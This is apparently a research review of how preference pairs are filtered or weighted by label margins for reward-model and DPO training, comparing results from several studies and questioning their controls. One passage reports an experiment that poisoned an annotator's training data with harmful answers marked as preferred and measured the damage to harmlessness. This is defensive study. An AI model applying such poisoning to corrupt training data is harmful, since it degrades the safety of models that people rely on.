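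Reward models trained on the robust half learned faster and ranked held-out helpfulness pairs more accurately than those trained on either of the other halves. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves. Policies trained against the robust-half reward model also beat policies trained against the full-data one, but that comparison had no random half as a control, so it is hard to say how much the choice of pairs contributed.

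Zhang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. This exchange is meant to stop a model from keeping the labels that agree with its own mistakes. Each model leaves out 20% of the batch, or 30% when the researchers have flipped 40% of the labels. Each pass over the data also starts with wide-margin pairs and moves to narrow-margin ones.

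The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for 3-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF.

| Training method | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model filters by its own loss | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Wide margins first, nothing dropped | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two models filter for each other | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
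| Mutual filtering, wide margins first | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Reordering the pairs without removing any added about 7 points, more than a single model gained by filtering its own data. The full method also gained slightly more on the original labels than on labels with 40% flipped, so detecting flipped labels cannot explain all of the improvement.

On HH-RLHF's own test pairs the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 72.4% with the original labels and from 60.0 to 61.1% with 40% flipped. Noise in the test labels accounts for some of the difference. If a share ε of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise in HH-RLHF at 20 to 30%, which would cut any measured improvement by about half. RewardBench consists of pairs whose better answer can be verified, so its labels should be cleaner. However,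 a filtered test set can overstate a gain.

This method mostly removes suspected mistakes and keeps close pairs. A reward model with an accuracy near 70% scores the rejected response higher on about 30% of held-out pairs. If the training pairs are similar, the 20% with the highest loss are all pairs where the model scores the rejected response higher, so near-ties are kept. High loss is a good indicator of randomly flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the highest-loss 40% of pairs were flipped ones under the collaborative method and 78% under ordinary training. Removing all of those highest-loss pairs would therefore cut the noise rate from 40% to about 11% or 15%, respectively.

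### Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues used the opposite rule, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. They computed the gaps from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on the selected pairs. The table compares its accuracy on RewardBench with that of models trained on all the pairs, on a random 10%, and on the 10% chosen by SDPO, an existing method that favours pairs with wide policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty.

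| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes, 385,000 pairs) | 70.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Skywork (77,000 pairs) | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| RLHFlow (100,000 pairs) | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

Reward models trained on small-gap pairs beat those trained on a random subset on every dataset, by 1 to 4 points, but beat those trained on the full data only on SHP. The paper states that its method outperforms full-data training in over 67.5% of cases. In its table of reward-model results, the method does so in 11 of 20 cases (55%), counting both category scores and totals.

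SDPO also beat the random subset on all four datasets. Two opposing selection rules therefore both helped, which suggests that almost any sensible way of choosing a 10% subset beats random selection.

The totals do not show the large differences between categories. On Skywork, the small-gap model scored 77.9% on the harder chat pairs, against 68.9% for the full data and 64.3% for the random subset. On reasoning it scored 61.4%, slightly below the random subset and well below the 83.5% for the full data. In all four datasets, training on small-gap pairs gave lower reasoning scores than training on the full data.

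Qi and colleagues also trained on larger shares of SHP. Accuracy was 62.8% with the 5% of pairs with the smallest gaps, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%, and it stayed between 69.8% and 70.8% with 20% or more. Even 15% of SHP is nearly 58,000 pairs, so accuracy may have leveled off more because of the dataset's size than because of which pairs are informative.

These results conflict less with Lin and colleagues' findings than they seem to. Lin and colleagues measured margins with a model trained on the same labels, so a small margin often meant that the labels of similar pairs contradicted each other. Qi and colleagues took their gaps from a separate policy. UltraFeedback also pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, so its labels had already passed something like a margin filter before selection. A small implicit gap there can mean that the policy has not yet learned a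 fairly reliable label. But this explanation is incomplete, because the rule also worked on human-labelled data from Anthropic, where it scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for the full data.

The two rules can also work together. *RightDiff* (2026) starts with about 109,000 pairs and drops those where a very large judge, Qwen3.5-397B, disagrees with the original label. The reward model being trained then judges each remaining pair eight times, and *RightDiff* samples 5,000 pairs for reinforcement learning from those the model gets right two to six times.

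### When the judge is smaller than the reward model

In these experiments, the labels came mostly from people or strong models, and the selector was usually at least as large as the reward model. In the weak-to-strong case, the labels come from a weaker model and the selector is smaller than the reward model. In the best-known early test, by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, reward models usually closed only about 10% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels. Their models typically closed much more of the gap on ordinary language tasks.

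Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with newer open models. They trained a small judge on half of a dataset's original labels, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a larger reward model on the judge's labels. The judge was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters or a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and the reward model had 8 billion. They used soft labels and did not filter by the judge's margin.

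The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset, averaged over three runs. The last column is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels, which came from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback and from people in the other two datasets.

| Judge and dataset | Judge | Student, soft labels | Student with confidence loss | Trained on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 79.3 |
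| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.1 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 77.4 |

The confidence loss, one of the baselines, adds a term from Burns and colleagues that rewards the student for confident predictions so that it copies fewer of the judge's mistakes. The paper calls it "confidence-based" and in one sentence "confidence-based filtering", but it drops no pairs and does not use the judge's margin. It helped the Qwen students in the table and hurt the Llama students, but neither result is evidence about filtering.

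Le and colleagues removed pairs with equally rated answers from both the training and test sets. This makes the tests slightly easier, but it applies equally to every method in the table.

Accuracy fell sharply on other datasets. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where its judge scored 53.0%. Le and colleagues conclude that gains on the source dataset often fail to transfer. For example, a Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its judge by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, another safety dataset. Students trained on plain soft labels still beat their judges in 22 of the 24 transfer tests. When transfer was poor, it was more often because judge and student both did badly on the new data than because the student fell behind its judge.

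Weak labels caused only a small part of that loss. On average, the students were 6.4 points less accurate on a new dataset than a strong model trained on that dataset's own original labels. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels was 5.2 points behind, so the judge's mistakes account for about 1.2 points. Filtering out all of those mistakes would have little effect on the other 5.2 points.

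On the source dataset, the average student was 1.0 point behind the model trained on the original labels, so cleaner labels had little room to help there either. HelpSteer3 was the exception, with a gap of 3.6 points for Llama and 6.6 for Qwen. However, its students had only 8,854 training pairs, so a hard filter would remove data where the loss would hurt most, unless the developer replaced the dropped pairs.

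The closest evidence on a small model selecting preference pairs for a larger one comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of collaborative training between models of different sizes. A smaller selector helped, but less than one of equal size. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model scored 73.0% on RewardBench after ordinary training on HH-RLHF. Collaborative training raised the score to 82.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama partner and to 86.2% with another 7-billion Qwen model. For an 8-billion Llama model, the score was 71.6% alone, 79.2% with the 3-billion partner and 81.2% with a partner of its own size. The collaborative scores are for the better of the two models in each pair, presumably the larger one when the sizes differed.

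That result may not carry over to a weak annotator, because it came from human labels. The small model could disagree with those labels, and it dropped the pairs where it disagreed most. When a judge produces the labels, the same rule can only drop the pairs with the smallest margins, so mistakes the judge makes with a wide margin stay in the data. The larger model's loss might reveal some of these mistakes, but its first judgments come from training on the same labels.

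None of these studies filters a small judge's labels by that judge's own margin and then trains a larger reward model on the labels that remain. Whether this works better than training on soft labels is therefore still unknown. A developer could test it by training the larger model three times, on all the soft labels, on the half with the widest margins, and on a random half, then comparing the results on unfiltered pairs from the source dataset and at least one other.

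## Stronger policies trained on a weak annotator's confident labels

Afzali and colleagues ran a similar test with policies instead of reward models. They filtered the annotator's labels by its own margin, weighted them by its confidence, and compared both methods with human labels. Both seem to help, but the paper's figures aren't enough to tell by how much or which is better.

### Unfiltered labels from a small annotator

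The work builds on *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), which used every label at full strength. Tao and Li trained a 125-million-parameter model from Meta's OPT family on part of HH-RLHF, used it to label the remaining pairs, and trained larger policies on those labels with ordinary DPO. They then scored the policies' answers with a separate reward model, and the average score is the "gold reward".

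A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy scored 4.84 when trained on the annotator's labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels for the same pairs. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. These are standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37, so the weak labels did about as well as the human ones, but the difference is too small to conclude that they did better. Annotators with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same result.

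These results came from labels that matched human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li then removed the pairs where the two disagreed, which is a perfect filter if the human labels are right. For comparison, they took human labels, reversed a random 39.4% of them, and removed the reversed ones. The table shows the gold reward of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which scored about 2.2 before any training.

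| Labels used | Annotator's labels | Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only those that match people's | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only those that contradict people's | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Removing random reversals helped a lot, but removing the annotator's disagreements with people had no effect. Most of the disagreements were over answers of similar quality. On average, the annotator's choice scored 2.27 points higher in gold reward than the other answer when people agreed with it, and only 0.36 points lower when they disagreed. The annotator's choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of the disagreements.

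The two columns have equal noise only when measured against human labels, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that the kind of error matters little at equal noise rates. Reversing a human label at random usually makes a right label wrong, whereas the gold reward model agreed with the annotator in almost half of the cases where the annotator and people disagreed. The randomly reversed set therefore probably contains many more real errors.

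If a weak annotator's mistakes do so little harm, removing them with a margin filter can gain little. One comparison in the table is more encouraging. It uses two equally large sets of human labels, one containing only labels the annotator agreed with and the other sampled at random. The first set gave a gold reward 0.21 higher, but this difference is smaller than the spread between data splits, so it is only a hint that an annotator's agreement picks out better pairs.

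### A more accurate annotator

Afzali and colleagues train their annotator as a reward model, whereas Tao and Li rely on implicit rewards. After removing long pairs from HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues have 70,781 training pairs. They train the annotator with five passes over the 30% that have human labels, about 21,000 pairs.

Afzali and colleagues' annotators matched human labels on 64.8% of the remaining pairs, averaged over two models and three versions of HH-RLHF (harmlessness pairs, helpfulness pairs and both together). Their re-run of Tao and Li's recipe reached 54.9% and took twice as long to train. On the combined dataset, the re-run reached 52.1% with the same OPT model, while Tao and Li report 60.6%. The studies used different amounts of labelled data and different length limits, which may account for some of the gap. One passage in Afzali and colleagues' paper describes the comparison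 as picking the answer with the higher probability, without dividing by the reference model's probability. That would favour short answers, but the appendix gives the correct ratio.

Accuracy levels off quickly. The OPT annotator reached 60.4% with 10% of the data, 64.8% with 30% and 64.9% with 50%. In the Qwen family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the average from 62.5% to 65.7%. Errors in the human labels probably contribute to this ceiling. If a quarter of the human labels were wrong at random, an annotator that was right 80% of the time would match only 65% of them. The real accuracy is likely lower than 80%, because an annotator trained on these labels also learns any systematic mistakes in them.

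An annotator that reads both answers together did worse than one that scores them separately. Afzali and colleagues trained a joint annotator with 500 million parameters and used it to label and weight pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy scored 71.6% on HH-RLHF and 62.2% on summaries, compared with 75.2% and 64.4% using separate scores. They computed the weight from the annotator's output with the answers in only one order, so any position bias affected the confidence.

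### How they measured improvement

These percentages are gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a public reward model scores the trained policy's answer above one from the same policy before preference training. This is nearly the same as the win rate in Gao and colleagues' simulations.

Policies trained on human labels and on weak labels are hard to compare because each is measured against its own starting point, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Better labels may produce a starting point that is harder to beat. Afzali and colleagues warn that larger models have stronger starting points and so less room to improve, and the same warning applies when comparing label sources. When Tao and Li skipped the fine-tuning stage, the gold reward of their weakly supervised policy fell from 4.84 to 3.83.

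Comparisons between policies that use the same annotator should be safer, since their starting points should be similar. Afzali and colleagues also directly compared the answers of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies, one trained with confidence weighting and the other on human labels. This test doesn't depend on the starting points, and the weighted policy won on more than half the prompts in all four datasets.

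### Filtering and weighting on the same labels

The table gives gold reward accuracy for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy with the OPT annotator and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with the Qwen annotator. "Both" means the combined dataset. The last column averages the six results.

| Training labels | OPT, harmless | OPT, helpful | OPT, both | Qwen, harmless | Qwen, helpful | Qwen, both | Average |
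|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 66.2 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| Annotator, all pairs | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 52.3 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Top 75% | 67.7 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Top 50% | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| Top 40% | 70.5 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Top 30% | 72.3 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 71.3 | 68.5 |
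| Weight 2σ(m) − 1, all pairs | 72.9 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

Training on the top 30% beat training on all the annotator's labels in every column, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. The averages rise at every step from 100% down to 30%, as expected if wide margins mark better training pairs. The Qwen policy's average rose from 60.8 with all the labels to 66.9 with the top 30%.

The experiment has no random 30% subset for comparison, though, and every policy made five passes over its data, so the filtered ones also trained for fewer steps. This could hurt or help them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO began to do worse in its third pass, and a policy that takes fewer steps may stop before that happens. Afzali and colleagues also don't report how often the top 30% of labels matched people's, so it's unclear whether the kept labels were more accurate or the responses in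 those pairs were only further apart in quality.

Weighting has the best result in every column and averages 3.8 points above the top 30%. Most of that lead comes from one cell, Qwen on helpfulness, where weighting is 12.1 points ahead. Without that cell, the average lead is 2.1 points.

A bigger problem is that the weighting results seem to come from a different set of runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Afzali and colleagues compare weighting with human labels on the combined dataset, where the human-label scores are much higher than those in the table above. They don't explain the difference.

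| Policy, combined dataset | Human labels, filtering runs | Top 30% | Human labels, weighting runs | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 64.4 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 61.8 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 75.2 |

Filtering gained 3.3 points for OPT and 9.5 for Qwen, while weighting lost 1.6 points for OPT and gained 4.1 for Qwen. Each change is relative to the human-label result from that method's own runs. By this comparison, filtering is the better method.

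The comparison of weighting functions points to the same problem. With the Qwen models, Afzali and colleagues tried four weights, and averaged over the same three versions of HH-RLHF they scored as follows:

- 2σ(m) − 1: 72.7
- min(0.2m, 1): 70.1
- σ(m): 69.4
- min(m, 1): 68.4

The weight σ(m) ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so training with it is close to training with no weights. Yet the policy trained with it scored 69.4, compared with 60.8 for the policy trained on the same annotator's unweighted labels. On helpfulness, the scores were 67.8 and 52.3. Such a mild weight is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, so something else probably differed between the runs.

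If σ(m) is a fair stand-in for unweighted training, weighting by 2σ(m) − 1 gains about 3 points for Qwen, not the 12 that the first table implies. That modest gain comes from a single run and is about half of what the top 30% filter gained for Qwen within its own runs, so it is still unclear whether filtering or weighting works better. Weighting has the practical advantage of having no threshold to tune. With filtering, the best share of labels to keep was 30% in four of the six columns and 40% in the other two, and Afzali and colleagues report that performance drops when the cut-off is badly chosen.

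The scores of the other weights fit the idea that separating close pairs from clear ones helps. The lowest score went to min(m, 1), which gives margins of 1 and 5 the same weight, although a calibrated annotator makes far fewer mistakes at 5. The version that keeps rising until a margin of 5 scored 1.7 points higher, but differences this small could easily be luck.

### Larger policies, and the comparison with older methods

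The next table gives the results by policy size. The Tao and Li column shows results from the re-run of their method, and the policies in all three columns trained on the same pairs.

| Policy | HH-RLHF, human | HH-RLHF, Tao and Li | HH-RLHF, weighting | Summaries, human | Summaries, Tao and Li | Summaries, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 59.5 |
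| OPT 2.7B | 55.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 56.1 | 62.8 | 67.6 | 57.5 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| OPT 13B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.4 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.1 | 72.0 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |

Policies trained with weighting beat the re-run in 15 of 16 comparisons and beat policies trained on human labels in 14. The two exceptions against human labels were the smallest OPT policy on HH-RLHF and the largest on summaries. But the weighted policies also had a better annotator, whose labels matched people's about 65% of the time instead of 55%. Because the annotator and the weighting changed together, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of weighting.

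The advantage of the annotator's confident labels over human labels shrinks as the Qwen policy grows from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, from 9.9 points to 1.8 on HH-RLHF and from 8.5 to 1.8 on summaries. OPT shows the same decline on summaries but not on HH-RLHF. Afzali and colleagues suggest that larger policies start out stronger, which would explain the decline. It could also occur if larger policies need less guidance from labels. For Qwen, the gain is smallest when the policy is largest relative to its annotator, the situation weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for.

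Results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy also cast doubt on the metric. Its best HH-RLHF score, 81.4, came from the re-run of Tao and Li's method, whose Qwen annotator matched people on only 52.6% of that dataset. Human labels gave 78.8. Labels that agree with people only slightly more often than chance shouldn't beat human labels unless much of the score comes from something other than label accuracy. Possible explanations are a weaker starting point, or preferences that the annotator and the gold reward model share but the human labellers didn't have.

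Afzali and colleagues also tried weighting with two other training losses, robust DPO (set for a 10% noise rate) and Identity Preference Optimization, which pulls the policy's implicit margin towards a fixed target so it can't keep growing. Across the three losses, three datasets and two model families, weighting raised the average by 3.4 points over the unweighted re-run and 3.3 over human labels. The paper reports these gains as 5.2% and 5%, which seem to be relative increases. Robust DPO was no better than ordinary DPO on the unweighted labels, but weighted robust DPO beat weighted DPO in both model families.

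The paper reports a single training run for each setting. It estimates uncertainty by splitting the test prompts into three parts, and most scores varied by 1 to 5 points between the parts. This doesn't measure how much scores would vary if the same policy were trained again. A lead of 2 or 3 points in one cell is therefore weak evidence, but leads in the same direction across so many cells are hard to attribute to chance.

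GPT-4 and the reward model ranked the policies similarly on average, but sometimes differed on whether a policy had improved at all. On HH-RLHF, the 13-billion-parameter OPT policies trained with ordinary DPO on human labels and on unweighted weak labels won only 43.9% and 44.6% of GPT-4's comparisons, respectively, although the reward model had put both near 57%. The weighted policy won 51.9%. The prompt that Afzali and colleagues print puts the trained policy's answer first, so position bias may have raised all of these GPT-4 win rates unless they also ran the other order.

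The policies trained on human labels had no filter or weighting either. Afzali and colleagues present the results as weak labels beating human ones, and a policy trained with 30% of the human labels and weighting did beat one trained on all of them, by an average of 2.4 points for OPT and 5.5 for Qwen over four datasets. But a developer who has the human labels could also weight them by the annotator's margin. If the gain comes from choosing better pairs, human labels should benefit too, and the paper doesn't rule that out.

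### When the annotator is confidently wrong

Afzali and colleagues call their weight "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but they don't test whether σ(m) matches the annotator's real accuracy. They print some randomly chosen disagreements between the annotator and people. In one, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and the annotator prefers "You can download it from your browser" to an answer that recommends a website. This pair gets a weight of 0.9999, which corresponds to a margin of almost 10. The low-weight examples are more reassuring. In one, both printed answers read "You're welcome", and the pair gets a weight of 0.03.

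The weights helped little when the annotator labeled unfamiliar answers. In an online version of the method, the 3-billion Qwen policy writes new answers during training and the annotator labels them. The weighted policy scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF and 46.2% on summaries, and the unweighted one 56.3% and 44.1%. With a public reward model the same size as the annotator, the scores were 85.3% and 66.9%. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the policy's answers and those the annotator was trained on. Their comparison with the ordinary offline method understates the drop, because the offline scores they list for the 3-billion Qwen policy (61.3% and 56.6%) are identical to those of the 13-billion OPT policy in their main results. The main results give the 3-billion Qwen policy 73.3% and 62.7%.

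If developers replace the pairs that a filter removes, the annotator's margins on the new answers may be much less informative than its margins on the original data. Developers would need some fresh human labels to check.

Weighting doesn't remove a slant in the annotator's training data either. When that data had four helpfulness pairs for each harmlessness pair instead of an even split, the weighted policy scored 3.5 points higher on helpfulness and 4.4 lower on harmlessness, while the unweighted policy scored 3.5 higher and 4.9 lower. Afzali and colleagues also deliberately poisoned the annotator's training data with harmful answers marked as preferred. Raising the poisoned share from 5 to 20% lowered the weighted policy's harmlessness score from 69.3 to 65.1 and the unweighted policy's from 70.1 to 62.2. Weighting seems to have reduced the damage here, but it can't remove it, because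 an annotator that has learned to prefer harmful answers can prefer them with wide margins.

### Other ways to use a weak model's signal

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a weak model to write better answers and doesn't filter or weight pairs. The method uses two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one from before preference training and one from after. At each word, it favours choices that are likely under the trained copy and that became more likely through training, so the finished answer tends to have a high implicit reward. The strong model first fine-tunes on these answers, then trains with DPO on pairs in which the weak model's answer is chosen and the strong model's own new answer is rejected.

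No judge compares the two answers in a pair. The researchers argue that the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward on average, so individual pairs could still be the wrong way round, and they have no threshold to catch those. A margin filter might therefore help.

The paper is useful here mainly as an independent test of Tao and Li's unfiltered method, with 3-billion-parameter annotators and two public benchmarks on which a GPT-4 judge compares each policy with a fixed GPT-4 opponent. Neither the opponent nor the judge depends on the training labels, which avoids the starting-point problem. With the unfiltered labels, the average win rate rose from 35.2% to 43.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and from 26.5% to 32.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The contrastive method reached 52.7% and 41.6%, respectively. Unfiltered weak labels can therefore improve a policy that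 is already a competent assistant, but the paper has no comparison with a filtered version of the same labels.

RAVEN, a method from Jeon and colleagues, uses a kind of filter only in the first stage of training. It trains several weak annotators from different random seeds. The strong model starts on the examples where all the annotators agree, then moves to the full data and learns a weight for each annotator rather than for each pair. In their preference test, 500-million-parameter annotators learned from helpfulness data and labelled harmlessness data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative for preference alignment, measured by GPT-4o's comparisons. That figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the agreed examples. Starting on those examples and adding the rest later does avoid permanently discarding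 pairs, as a hard filter would.

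## Policy results with other judges, and why they conflict

Afzali and colleagues filtered a small annotator's labels by that annotator's own margin. Most other policy experiments use a judge at least as large as the policy, and their results conflict. In some, wide-margin pairs make the best training data, in others close pairs do, and in one the margin hardly matters. Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure the margin in different ways.

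### Answers from fixed points in the score range

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained 84 policies to test how far apart in score the two answers in a pair should be. For each prompt, they drew 200 answers from the policy and scored them with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that prompt's scores and picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. These form 21 kinds of pair, and Xiao and colleagues trained one DPO policy on each kind for each of four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

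A GPT-4 judge scored the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 by comparing their answers to 805 prompts with fixed reference answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, of 23.75%. Training on pairs of answers at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ raised it to 48.18%, and these pairs gave the best result in most cases. Pairs at μ + 2σ and μ + σ raised it only to 34.63%. None of the 84 policies scored below its starting model, so close pairs were worse than wide ones but better than no preference training.

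A repeat with 400 answers per prompt shows most clearly how the win rate depends on the gap. The table lists length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen answer at μ + 2σ | Chosen answer has the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 39.35 | 42.01 |
| μ − 2σ | 50.71 | 49.09 |
| μ − σ | 48.41 | 48.27 |
| μ | 46.79 | 48.21 |
| μ + σ | 35.15 | 42.32 |
| μ + 2σ | n/a | 28.42 |

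With the chosen answer fixed at μ + 2σ, halving the gap from 4σ to 2σ lowered performance by about 4 points, and halving it again lowered it by about 12 more. But narrowing the gap this way also makes the rejected answer better. At a gap of σ, the rejected answer is at μ + σ, which is better than about 84% of what the policy writes, so part of the drop may come from training the policy away from good answers.

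These experiments took a pair from every prompt for every dataset, so they do not test a hard filter. Xiao and colleagues measured each gap relative to the spread of scores for that prompt. If a policy's 200 answers to a simple question are almost equally good, the prompt still yields a 4σ pair, even though the judge margin may be close to zero. A hard filter would drop that pair. The result supports choosing a widely separated pair for each prompt, but it gives little evidence on whether to discard prompts whose answers are all similar.

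Some of the baselines show the same pattern with fewer samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 31.86% when trained on pairs of two sampled answers labeled by the reward model, and 45.23% when trained on the best and worst of five. The best-and-worst pairs also did better on the other three models, by 1 to 9 points, with the same number of training pairs.

Widening the gap further lowered the win rate, from 46.88% with the best and worst of 20 answers to 42.98% with 60 answers and 42.01% with 400. Xiao and colleagues argue that the learning signal saturates when the reward gap is very large. Their formula uses the reward model's gap in place of the implicit margin in the DPO loss. That margin is zero for every pair at the first training step, so their argument is incomplete. Pairs of the best and worst answers did give the lowest training loss, which suggests that the policy learned them quickly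 and then had little left to learn. The worst of 400 answers is probably broken or bizarre, and a policy can learn to avoid such answers without learning much about ordinary ones.

To fix this, they take the rejected answer from only five samples and the chosen answer from all of them. Win rates then rose on all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Results were similar with a second reward model, Skywork.

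### Minimum gaps from one point to five

Tsai and colleagues varied the filter threshold in their study of Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates them from 0 to 6 alongside its own answer. The policy then trains with DPO on the pairs whose ratings differ by at least the threshold. The win rates below are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as judge. Before this training, the model scored 31.71%.

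| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13 |

The strictest threshold selected about 1% as many pairs as the loosest, but the win rate barely changed. The five win rates are within 2.4 points of each other, and each comes from a single run. The standard error of a raw win rate in this study can reach 1.9 points, so the small peak at a gap of 3 is not evidence that 3 is the best threshold.

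Two interpretations fit these numbers. Each wide-gap pair may be far more useful than a narrow-gap pair, so that 1,815 of them are as useful as 148,764. Or the policy may gain most of what this procedure can offer from a small amount of any data. Another sweep by Tsai and colleagues supports the second interpretation. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from one to seven raised the number of selected pairs from 6,733 to 68,819, but the win rate stayed between 43.90 and 45.96%. That sweep used a different configuration, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

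Training on a random subset of 1,815 pairs would have distinguished between the two interpretations, but Tsai and colleagues did not do this. They also did not train on unfiltered pairs. Even their loosest threshold excludes ties, so the sweep only compares different filters. They note that Rosset and colleagues, who developed the method, found that filtering beat training on all pairs.

### Filtering by two margins at once

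Deng and colleagues ran the controls the previous two studies lack. They computed two signed gaps for each labelled pair. One came from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The other was the implicit margin of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. They selected 2,000 pairs in several ways and trained a fresh 3-billion-parameter policy on each selection.

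The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won against reference answers, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Training pairs | TL;DR summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 70.3 | 61.5 |
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward-model gap: highest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward-model gap: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward-model gap: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
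| Implicit gap: highest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit gap: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit gap: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both gaps, multiplied | 83.3 | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on near-zero pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. A random subset also contains pairs with strongly negative gaps, which are harmful on their own, so its clear pairs must have made up for them. But training on near-zero pairs always improved on the starting model, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that models learn something from close pairs.

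Neither gap was reliable alone. Pairs with the widest reward-model gaps did slightly worse than random pairs on HH-RLHF, and training on pairs with the widest implicit margins left the summarising policy worse than it was before. Deng and colleagues convert each gap to a number between 0 and 1 and combine the two as if they were independent probabilities that the label is right. Multiplying helps because a pair then needs a wide gap on both measures.

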